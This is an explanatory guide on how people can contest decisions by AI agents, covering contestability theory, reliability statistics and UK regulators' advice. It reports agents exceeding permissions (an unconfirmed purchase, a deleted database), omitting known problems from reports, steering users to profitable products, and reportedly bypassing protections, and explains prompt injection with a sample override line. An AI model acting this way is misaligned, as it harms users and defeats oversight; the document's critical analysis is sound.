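# Public guidance on AI agents and ways to contest their decisions

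## What does it mean to contest an AI agent's decision?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in other systems, such as paying, booking, sending or deleting, without instructions for each step. People use agents to shop and manage their diaries, and companies use them to handle complaints and issue refunds. Agents sometimes get these tasks wrong. Contesting an agent's decision means claiming that something it decided or did was wrong and asking someone to reconsider it. How hard this is depends a good deal on whose agent it was.

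### What makes a system an agent

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The European Commission notes in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that EU law does not define it, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, still covers agents through its general definitions of AI systems and models. The Commission finds broad agreement on the basic idea that an agent takes in information from its environment, processes it, and then acts in ways that may change that environment.

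*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional automation. A chatbot mainly produces replies and leaves the person to act on them. Traditional automation acts, but it follows rules written in advance. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, looks up live data and decides when to act and when to ask for confirmation. It may also make payments and remember past dealings. The CMA describes the change as a shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes".

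An AI agent's decision can be harder to contest than one made by an older automated system. An older credit-scoring system makes one yes-or-no decision from a fixed list of inputs, so it is clear what to dispute. An agent that books a trip makes dozens of small choices, such as which site to open, which fare to pick and which date to enter. Any of them can be wrong, and the person may see only the last. An agent's mistake also does harm sooner. A chatbot's wrong answer about train times does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent that makes a wrong booking has already spent the person's money.

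### How many people use them

In March 2026 the CMA described the agents that consumers met as narrow, with limited authority and frequent hand-overs to human staff. That description was soon out of date. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the US and Canada in September, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people there had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, since internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed that a few weeks after the launch a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Zuckerberg put daily use at around 25% of users, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*.

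Shopping is the most common use. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* puts the average purchase at $200, while Asianet Newsable reports a weaker claim from the same call, that more than a quarter of users average over $200. Either way, people are spending enough that they will want their money back when something goes wrong.

Muse reached the UK in November, with the ticket seller Trainline and the airline easyJet among its partners. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, books travel and chases refunds, and that keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta promises that Muse will ask for approval before important actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI's equivalent agents, called Dots, became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. *Bringing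 dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other uses, having a Dot notice when a recently bought television drops in price and start a refund request once the user approves. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers, though the number who use Dots may be far smaller.

### Three relationships

Disputes about agents arise in three relationships, and one invented example, the traveller's case, contains all of them.

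A traveller asks her AI agent to book a train for Friday, and a hotel for herself and a companion. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday. She approved the purchase, but the approval prompt showed the route and price and not the date. She asks the rail company for a refund, and the company's own agent refuses. Her agent has also filled in the hotel's booking form with the companion's date of birth, phone number and a note about a health condition. It found these details in her email, and the hotel needed none of them.

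In the dispute over the ticket, the traveller is a user challenging her own agent and its developer, the company that built it. She has good access to evidence, since she knows what she asked for and can look at what the agent did. But she was nominally in charge, which weakens her case. She gave the instruction, granted the agent access to her card, and pressed the button. Most academic work on contesting decisions is about people subject to an institution's decision, so it fits her position badly.

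With the refund, she is in the more familiar position of a person facing a deployer, an organisation that uses an agent in its dealings with people. Businesses already use agents to process refunds and handle service requests, and the CMA holds them responsible for how they treat customers, whether they use a person or an AI system. She therefore knows that the rail company is responsible, but she lacks the evidence because the company holds the record of how its agent reached the refusal.

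The companion is an affected third party, someone who neither uses the agent nor deals with its deployer. He has no contract with the developer and no account to check, and he probably doesn't know that an agent was involved. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Before the UK launch, Reuters reported that a Meta employee had received a reminder from Muse to reply to a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that Muse had delivered another message full of random bank balances. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) adds that most of the reported problems seem to come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. Still, the relative had presumably not agreed to let an agent read the message, and would have had no way to find out that one had.

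### Explanation, review and redress

Contesting a decision means making a claim and a request, and it may achieve nothing. The person hopes to get an explanation, a review or redress. An explanation describes how the decision was made and why it was supposed to be right. In a review, someone able to change the decision reconsiders it. Redress puts a wrong right through reversal, correction, repayment, compensation or apology.

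A person can get one of these without the others. The rail company might explain its refusal politely and in detail but have nobody with the authority to overturn it. A reviewer might fully agree with the companion's complaint but find nothing to reverse, because the hotel has already read the health note. His redress would have to take another form, such as deletion, an apology or money. But Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users cannot currently delete a single memory from a Dot, and have to delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained. If the companion asked the traveller to make her agent forget his health condition, she might have to either refuse or start again from nothing.

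*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) takes up an order for these events that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. The system makes a decision. The organisation tells the person about the decision and their right to contest it, and explains it. The person then lodges a challenge through some channel, and the challenge starts a review. Before any of this, somebody has to settle what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what sort of review applies. The sequence works well enough for the refund, but it fails at the second step for the companion, since nobody notifies him of anything. It also stops at the review, so it needs redress as a final step.

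### Contesting and recourse

In everyday English, "recourse" means roughly what redress means here. Researchers on automated decisions use the word more narrowly, for advice on what a person could change to get a different decision next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by whether the person accepts the decision as correct. After a loan refusal, someone seeking recourse accepts that the bank judged correctly and wants to know which debts to pay off, while someone contesting the refusal claims that the bank misjudged them and that they would have repaid the loan in full. Their other example is a student whose school accuses her of cheating in an exam. Advice on how to look less suspicious next time does not help her if she did not cheat.

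They also define two ways a decision can be wrong. Let $y$ be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. The "normatively correct" decision is to lend if the applicant would repay, so $d^* = y$. The bank cannot observe $y$, so it uses features $x$, such as salary and existing debts, and sets a threshold $\tau$ based on the risk it will bear. The "epistemically correct" decision $d(x)$ is to lend if the true probability of repayment, $p(x)$, is above $\tau$. The actual decision, $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, is to lend if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$, where $\hat{p}$ is a trained model's estimate of the probability and $\tilde{x}$ is the data on file, and either can be wrong. A decision is epistemically contestable if $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d(x)$, and normatively contestable if $\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) \neq d^*$.

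Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whom its model scores above 0.9. One applicant's true circumstances warrant a score of 0.95, but the model gives her 0.8 because her file still lists a debt that she has paid off. The bank breaches its own standard by refusing her. A second applicant's circumstances warrant 0.85, and the model gives him that score. The bank refuses him, as its policy requires, though he would have repaid the loan in full. He also has a good complaint, but to prove it he needs evidence that the bank's model doesn't consider.

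Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should sway a decision-maker who takes its own principles seriously: wrong data about the person, neglected information that would have overruled the decision, and disagreement about the person between equally well-supported models. They do not include standard explanations of a model's behaviour, arguing that these show at best that the model makes errors on cases similar to the person's, which is a poor reason to overturn the person's own decision.

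The framework only partly carries over to agents. Wrong data and neglected information apply directly to the refund, since the rail company's agent may have misread the fare type or ignored the fact that the Saturday train never ran. The framework fits the ticket purchase much less well, because buying for Saturday is judged by what the traveller asked for and was not a prediction about anybody. It also deliberately excludes challenges to the decision-maker's own rules, so it does not cover the complaint that a no-refund rule is itself unfair.

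The distinction matters in practice because an organisation can answer a challenge with recourse and appear helpful. "Choose a flexible fare next time" may be good advice, but it assumes that the refusal was right, which is the point in dispute. Huang and Grote (2026) show in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the two purposes call for different information. For recourse, a rejected job applicant needs to know what he can change, for example that one more internship would have got him an interview. To contest the decision, he needs to know what should never have counted, for example that he would have got the interview if he were white. People tend to be unable to change the things that should never have counted, so one explanation will seldom serve both purposes. An employer who can choose which explanation to give has an obvious reason to prefer the one about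 the internship.

### A broad account and a narrow one

Scholars disagree about how much the word "contestability" should cover. The broad view comes from Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, who reviewed the research literature of 2016 to 2021 and distilled it into a framework for designers. On their account contestability is a property of the whole system, and human intervention must be possible throughout its life, including while developers are still building it. They list five features that a contestable system should have:

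- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools with which the people affected, or outsiders, can scrutinise the system

Six development practices accompany these, including quality assurance before and after release and third-party oversight. The underlying idea is a "procedural relationship" between the people subject to decisions and the humans who control the system. Having a human in the loop is not enough if the two sides cannot exchange arguments about the particular case.

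Huang and Grote, writing in August 2026, deliberately define contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They use "revoke" to include reviewing, correcting or rerunning the decision. An overturn standard would require enough information to reverse the decision, but they adopt a weaker triggering standard, under which the information need only show a serious enough possibility of error that a review should begin. They narrow the concept because the evidence that a system is fit to use on a whole population differs from the evidence that one person needs about one decision. Experts can check the evidence about the system on everybody's behalf, while the evidence about a single decision has to make sense to a layperson.

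The narrow account is useful because a company can fail to meet it. In the broad sense, a company could call its agent contestable by pointing to its testing programme and oversight board, even if a customer who was wrongly refused had no information on which to base a challenge. The triggering standard also seems right for agents, because a traveller who had to prove the rail company's error before anyone would look at the file would need the file to prove it.

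Huang and Grote's approach also has drawbacks. It leaves the person to detect the error, in a relationship that they call adversarial and in which the institution may prefer that nobody finds out. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* instead puts the burden on the operator to show that the decision was fair. Huang and Grote also assume full automation for simplicity, and set aside cases in which a human has the final say. (Data protection law draws a similar line around "solely automated" decisions, which affects who has a right to contest.) Agents with approval prompts mostly fall among the cases they set aside. The traveller pressed "approve", so any account of what went wrong has to cover what the prompt showed her as well as what the agent did.

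The triggering standard gives three different results in the traveller's case. The traveller easily meets it against her own agent, because her instruction was for Friday and the ticket is for Saturday. Whether she meets it against the rail company depends on whether the refusal came with any reasons. The companion cannot meet it, because he does not know there is anything to contest. An account that starts with an unfavourable decision and a person who has received it therefore offers him little. The broad account does better here, since it calls for designers to provide for scrutiny by outsiders before anything has gone wrong.

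## What can agents do reliably, and how do they fail?

AI agents became much more capable during 2026. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives them 240 real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. The jobs took people 29 hours on average, and professionals judge whether each agent's result is as good as the freelancer's. When the test began in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the jobs, as Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By 10 November 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, met it on 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). A client would still have to check each result to find out whether it was good enough.

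### What the best agents do well

"Computer use" means operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing as a person would. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores of 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 72.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such tasks. OpenAI says Astra can handle work such as online forms, customer records and calendars, and estimates that it spends about 40 minutes on each benchmark task. Tasks that take an agent that long are harder than most errands, so the success rate on a single web form is probably much higher. Scores are lower on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

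For office work, the research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked them as it would mark an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Had a person submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. A second round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none of the six models met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

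Epoch's standard is strict and its tasks come from a single employer, but its results also show what agents can already do reliably. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The agents generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a house style from examples.

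The standard test for customer service agents is τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated customers and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports τ-bench results for models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest models broke the rules much less often than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

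Agents are also good at completing purchases. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models each run a simulated online shop for a year and buy stock from suppliers. Only 73 of the 12,060 negotiations they concluded with honest suppliers ended without a deal, though this doesn't show whether they paid a good price.

All these scores measure a model together with its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The harness can matter more than the model. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots have their own harnesses, so readers can learn only a little about the product from its model's score.

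### Why a high average can hide unreliability

Suppose an agent places a household's weekly grocery order and gets it right with probability $p$. If the weeks are independent, so that $p$ is the same whatever happened in earlier weeks, the agent gets $k$ orders in a row right with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 8$, this is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so an agent that gets nine orders in ten right will probably make at least one mistake in eight weeks.

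Researchers call the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k. The latter is $1-(1-p)^k$ under the same assumption. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 97%, and its chance of three successes is 34.3%. The first number matters to someone who can discard bad attempts, such as a programmer choosing between drafts, while the second matters to a passenger, since a wrong booking costs money. Many research papers give neither number. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), they often report only the single-attempt rate, and too often base it on one run.

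The formula $p^k$ assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, which is usually false. Two agents can both score 90% even if one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. If each agent repeats a randomly chosen task eight times, the first has a 43% chance of succeeding every time, and the second has a 90% chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task $i$ its own success probability $\rho_i$. The chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts is then the average of $\rho_i^k$ over the tasks, which is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power $k$.

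Measurements fall between these two extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on an earlier version of OSWorld:

| Model | One attempt succeeds | All three succeed, if tasks were equally hard | All three succeed, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 35% | 61.2% |

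In ten attempts at each task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%. Retrying therefore helps only with the roughly 42% of tasks it completed some of the time, and not with the 22% it never completed. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the same failures kept recurring.

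Recurring failures also matter for contesting decisions. If the rail company's agent misreads one type of fare, it will probably wrongly refuse every passenger who holds that fare, even if its overall error rate is low.

A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has been tested on AA-AnalystAgent, in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its score on a single attempt could be 62.5%, if it fails the remaining questions every time, or about 91%, if every question is equally hard ($0.91^5 \approx 0.62$). An accountant would want to know which is true, because errors that recur on the same questions are at least predictable.

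Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability improves with capability. They ran 15 models five times on each task of τ-bench and of GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to how the user phrased a request, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might get different results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. The study covers two benchmarks and stops at mid-2026, so it may understate what current models can do.

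### Misreading the request

Some inconsistency comes from ambiguity in the request. The traveller asked for a hotel for herself and a companion, which leaves open whether she wants one room or two. Given the same request twice, an agent might book one room the first time and two the second, and both would be reasonable interpretations.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of clearer instructions by rewriting tasks to spell out what would count as success. The share of tasks that GPT-5 got right three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. For these two models, one attempt with a clear instruction worked about as well as letting the agent retry up to five times when told only that it had failed. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, gained more from the retries. The researchers took their clarifications from the test's own marking script, whereas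 ordinary users have no such script and may not realise they have left anything out.

More capable models do not always interpret requests better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models on sale, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted and often does more than the user asked for. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions.

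### Exceeding a permission

A permission is what the user or deployer has allowed an agent to access or do, and for how long. An agent can exceed its permissions even when its instructions are clear. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents from 2025. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

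In the Replit case, the prohibition was a written instruction, which a model can fail to follow. Without access rights to delete the database, the assistant could not have done so, however badly it misjudged the situation. The Operator case is more worrying for consumers because the confirmation step was meant to be the safeguard. These two incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often. The τ-bench results suggest that they are becoming rarer, since the benchmark counted unauthorised changes to a customer's booking as violations.

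### Reporting work as done when it is not

An agent usually reports to its user when it has finished, and the report can be wrong for two reasons. One is that the agent hasn't noticed its own mistake. When Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Its report described what had happened but wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

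The other reason is that the agent leaves out a problem it detected. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the safety document that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The user can't easily tell whether the agent missed a problem or left it out, because in both cases the agent confidently reports that the job is done.

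Mistakes also become harder to see as models improve. The AA-Briefcase benchmark gives agents office projects that draw on thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the projects, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, which are easy to notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources.

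Agents would be more useful if they could say when they were unsure. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task and found that recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent can be perfectly calibrated without showing the user which tasks it failed, for example by claiming 90% confidence on every task and succeeding on nine in ten. Models have become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse at this than older ones.

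### Obeying injected text

Prompt injection is text hidden in a page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and has no completely reliable way to tell which text it should obey. A person who reads "ignore your employer and send me the file" on a website knows that the instruction didn't come from their employer, and an agent usually makes the same distinction but sometimes fails to.

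The danger depends on what the agent can access and do. An agent that only reads the news can at worst give a misleading summary. One that reads its user's email, visits unfamiliar websites and sends messages could pass private information to a stranger. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, warns in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent managing an inbox could inadvertently share credentials or confidential emails. Injection is one way this could happen. It could also harm people other than the user. The traveller's inbox, for example, holds her companion's health details, and he has no say over which websites her agent visits.

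Ordinary reliability scores don't measure this risk. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks and measured only natural variation and accidental faults. Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of injected instructions. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The 1% is an invented figure, and real attempts are not independent, but an attacker needs only one success and can see which attempts fail and reword them.

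### Favouring the developer's interest

An agent can do what its developer intended and still serve its user badly. The CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The DRCF adds that undisclosed partnerships could shape what an agent recommends. Both describe a risk rather than a measured effect, so the evidence for this failure is much weaker than for the others.

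There are still good reasons to take steering seriously. A developer that earns a commission on only some bookings has a motive to favour those. The user would find this hard to notice because she sees the hotel the agent chose, not the ones it passed over. One suspicious booking wouldn't prove much, and if an agent often picks a partner's hotel, that may be because the partner's booking system works better with agents. Steering pushes in the same direction each time, whereas random errors can help or hurt the user, so detecting steering takes many transactions by many users. A regulator or researcher could collect that data, but an individual could not.

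### Bargaining against another agent

When both buyer and seller use agents, the price may depend on whose agent is better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models bargain with each other over consumer goods, where every dollar one side gained was lost by the other. The models differed widely in how well they bargained. Larger versions of Qwen, a Chinese model family, got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. The seller's choice of model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's, so a consumer may not be able to make up for a seller's advantage by paying for a better agent.

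In later experiments, more capable models did not always bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models in supply-chain bargaining. In one comparison, the small, old GPT-4o-mini earned an expected profit of \$2,782 as a buyer, against \$2,059 for the far more capable GPT-5.2. It did so even though 15.4% of its negotiations failed and 11.8% of its deals were irrational. The paper's explanation is that capable models tend towards balanced deals, whichever side they are on. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, apart from a trend within Google's Gemini series.

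A stronger agent does not always win, but the choice of agent makes a difference. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the best negotiator, Claude Opus 4.7, kept 81.1% of the bargaining range, and the worst, Kimi K2.6, kept 59.6%. None of the 18 models got a supplier down to cost. They also hardly ever walked away, and a seller who knows that has little reason to lower the price further. A poor bargain is the hardest of these failures to contest, because the agent bought what the user asked for, within budget, and without anyone breaking a rule.

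### What better models will and will not fix

Better models have already reduced many basic mistakes. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on a trial of Claude Fable 5.2, concludes that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). Agents are also completing more long tasks. In OpenAI's own research work, they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Mistyped dates and forgotten steps will probably keep getting rarer. Consistency may improve as well, though it has lagged behind so far.

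Agents also fail because they lack information. The clarification experiment changed the instructions but kept the same models, so part of the failure rate came from information the agent hadn't been given. A better model can make more sensible guesses or ask when it should, but it can't determine whether the traveller wants one room or two unless that detail is available to it.

Developers' incentives would also remain a problem with more capable models. Such a model would be better at finding the cheapest hotel, but also at finding the one that pays the highest commission, if its developer rewards that. In prompt injection and bargaining, the other side improves too, because attackers and sellers can use the same models as the user.

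Some actions cannot be undone. A more reliable agent will buy fewer wrong tickets, but each non-refundable one will cost as much as before. Deleting a database or showing someone's health note to a hotel may do irreparable harm. Low error rates can even raise the total loss if people then let agents make larger purchases and stop checking them.

### Which facts could a member of the public use?

Benchmark scores are of little use to most people. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't much help somebody decide whether to let an agent book a holiday, because the benchmark covers different tasks in a different harness. A few facts about how agents behave would be more useful.

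An agent's first success at a task is evidence that it will succeed again, but only at the same task under the same conditions. In the OSWorld experiment, when GPT-5 had done a task correctly once, the chance that it would also succeed on the next two attempts was about 79% (45.4 divided by 57.6). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was about 87%. Newer models may do better.

Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets 99% of purchases right and makes 50 a year, the chance of at least one wrong purchase that year is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, assuming errors are independent. People tend to take "99% reliable" to mean that an error won't happen to them, which understates this risk.

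Agents do best when the request is specific and the result is easy to check. Rewording a request can change the outcome. In customer service, the amount of money is the detail agents are most likely to get wrong. An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. A booking confirmation or bank statement is better evidence because it comes from somebody else.

For a user choosing between two agents, the most useful figures would be how often each agent's real purchases matched what users had asked for, broken down by type of purchase, and how often users got their money back when they did not match. The user would learn more from these than from any of the scores above. No benchmark can supply them, but developers hold many of the records needed to calculate them.

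## What is the public told about agents now?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the CMA recommend seven steps to anyone thinking about using an AI agent or chatbot. An ICO director, Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, lists them at the end of a blog post of 24 November, the rest of which is for companies. In short, they are:

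- Weigh the benefits against the risks. Agents make mistakes, and acting autonomously can magnify them.
- Check how much the agent can do without asking. Start with its most limited mode, and find out whether each permission is for one task or ongoing.
- Know what the agent can access, and review its permissions regularly.
- Check the privacy settings, including whether the company can use personal information to train AI or tailor advertising.
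- Start with limited access. There is no need to connect every account the agent suggests.
- Find out what the agent remembers, and how to switch off, edit or delete its memory.
- Think carefully before sharing personal information, including information about other people.

This is good advice about data. Four of the steps deal only with personal information, two deal mainly with permissions, and one mentions mistakes.

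If the traveller had followed all seven suggestions, she would probably not have connected her whole email account, so her agent would not have found the note about her companion's health. But she would still have the wrong ticket, because she approved a prompt that left out the date. The regulators suggest looking for settings that control when the agent needs approval, but they don't say what to check before giving it.

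Some of the advice also depends on controls that a product may not have. Dots, for example, do not let users delete individual memories. Someone who checks for this before signing up can at least choose another agent or share less with this one.

Users take most of these steps when setting up an agent, but the ICO itself doubts that information given at the start is enough. In October it asked organisations how they were managing the data protection risks of agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO questioned whether a general explanation before an agent starts work meets the legal duty of transparency, because the sources and recipients of data can change each time the agent runs. The ICO suggested that firms may need to add notifications and approval steps while the agent is working, even if these make it less convenient to use. It was writing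 about firms' duties, but the same problem affects a list of tips that someone reads once. Reviewing permissions regularly helps, though the user has to remember to do it.

### From the joint statement to Muse's launch

The regulators had less time to prepare than they expected. In January 2026, the ICO's *AI’ll get that!* predicted that personal shopping agents could arrive within five years, but Muse reached the UK less than eleven months later.

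Much of the regulators' public work on personal agents took place in the seven weeks before that launch. The ICO opened its call for evidence on 8 October. It also confirmed that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. The ICO said in its announcement that some agents had reportedly bypassed protections and accessed outside systems.

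The four members of the DRCF, which are the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom, published a joint statement on 30 October. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes it as covering the regulators' current work and how existing law applies to personal agents. *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the regulators welcomed personal agents but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They wanted businesses to think about how people give an agent permission to act, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how consumers can put things right.

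On 16 November, the four regulators then wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI (DRCF, 2026). The regulators expect firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements, according to the summary of the letter in Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Checking later changes matters to users because an update can give an agent new powers after they have chosen their settings. For example, an agent that could only check the status of an order might become able to return it.

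Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the day the ICO published the seven steps. Retailers including Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Asos and JD Sports had signed up as partners, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said Meta had changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer" after several weeks of talks, and that the CMA now needed to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary scheme for reporting to the ICO as the product develops.

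The change to Meta's terms may protect more people than the seven steps, since it applies to every user, including those who never read advice. But Cardell describes the change without saying what users can now claim that they couldn't before. The reporting scheme should help the ICO notice problems, but it gives users no new way to raise them. The scheme is voluntary, so Meta could presumably withdraw from it, though the ICO would keep its legal powers.

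Malcolm expects the ICO to publish further guidance in spring 2027, but it is for organisations. He also reports that the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents, co-sponsored by the ICO, in the week of the launch.

### What people expect from agents

After the joint statement, the DRCF published *Consumer Interest and AI*, a report on what people think of AI and expect from it. Lewis Silkin highlights two survey results that the report takes from other organisations' research. In one survey, 66% of consumers would trust AI to compare prices, but only 11% would trust it to place an order. In the other, 60% would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

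Other surveys have found similar caution about payments. In a YouGov poll reported in GoCardless' *Black Friday*, 13% of UK adults said they were likely to let AI make a payment for them in the next 12 months, while 19% said they had used an AI assistant to find the best deal in the past three months. GoCardless is a payments company with its own checkout for agents, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand. Research published by the FCA found that 13% of consumers would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and that willingness fell as the AI's autonomy rose.

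People's survey answers may not reflect what they do. Millions of people in North America set up Muse accounts within weeks of its launch, and the FCA research found that one in five people who already use AI for their finances had uploaded personal financial documents.

The 60% result suggests that people expect agents to be nearly perfect. An agent that gets 99% of purchases right still has a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in a year of 50 purchases. If every such mistake were noticed and 60% of the affected users left, the agent would lose nearly a quarter of its users that year. In practice, many would probably stay because they missed the mistake or could easily fix it. The seven steps include a warning that agents make mistakes, but no help in judging how many to expect.

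According to Lewis Silkin, the DRCF also found that experience with AI doesn't protect people from harm, and that many regular users don't understand how it works. Some consumers, including young people, trust systems too much when they seem authoritative or emotionally responsive. This is a concern because young adults are also more willing than older ones to let AI pay for things. In the GoCardless poll, 20% of those aged 18 to 24 were likely to do so, compared with 7% of those over 55.

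In the same poll, 32% were concerned about not knowing who would be responsible for a mistake, second only to the 36% concerned about fraud, hacking or stolen payment details. If an agent paid the wrong amount or the wrong business, 44% thought the company providing the agent should put it right, and 22% thought the payer should be accountable for having given permission. About a third chose neither answer, so the public has no settled view on who should pay.

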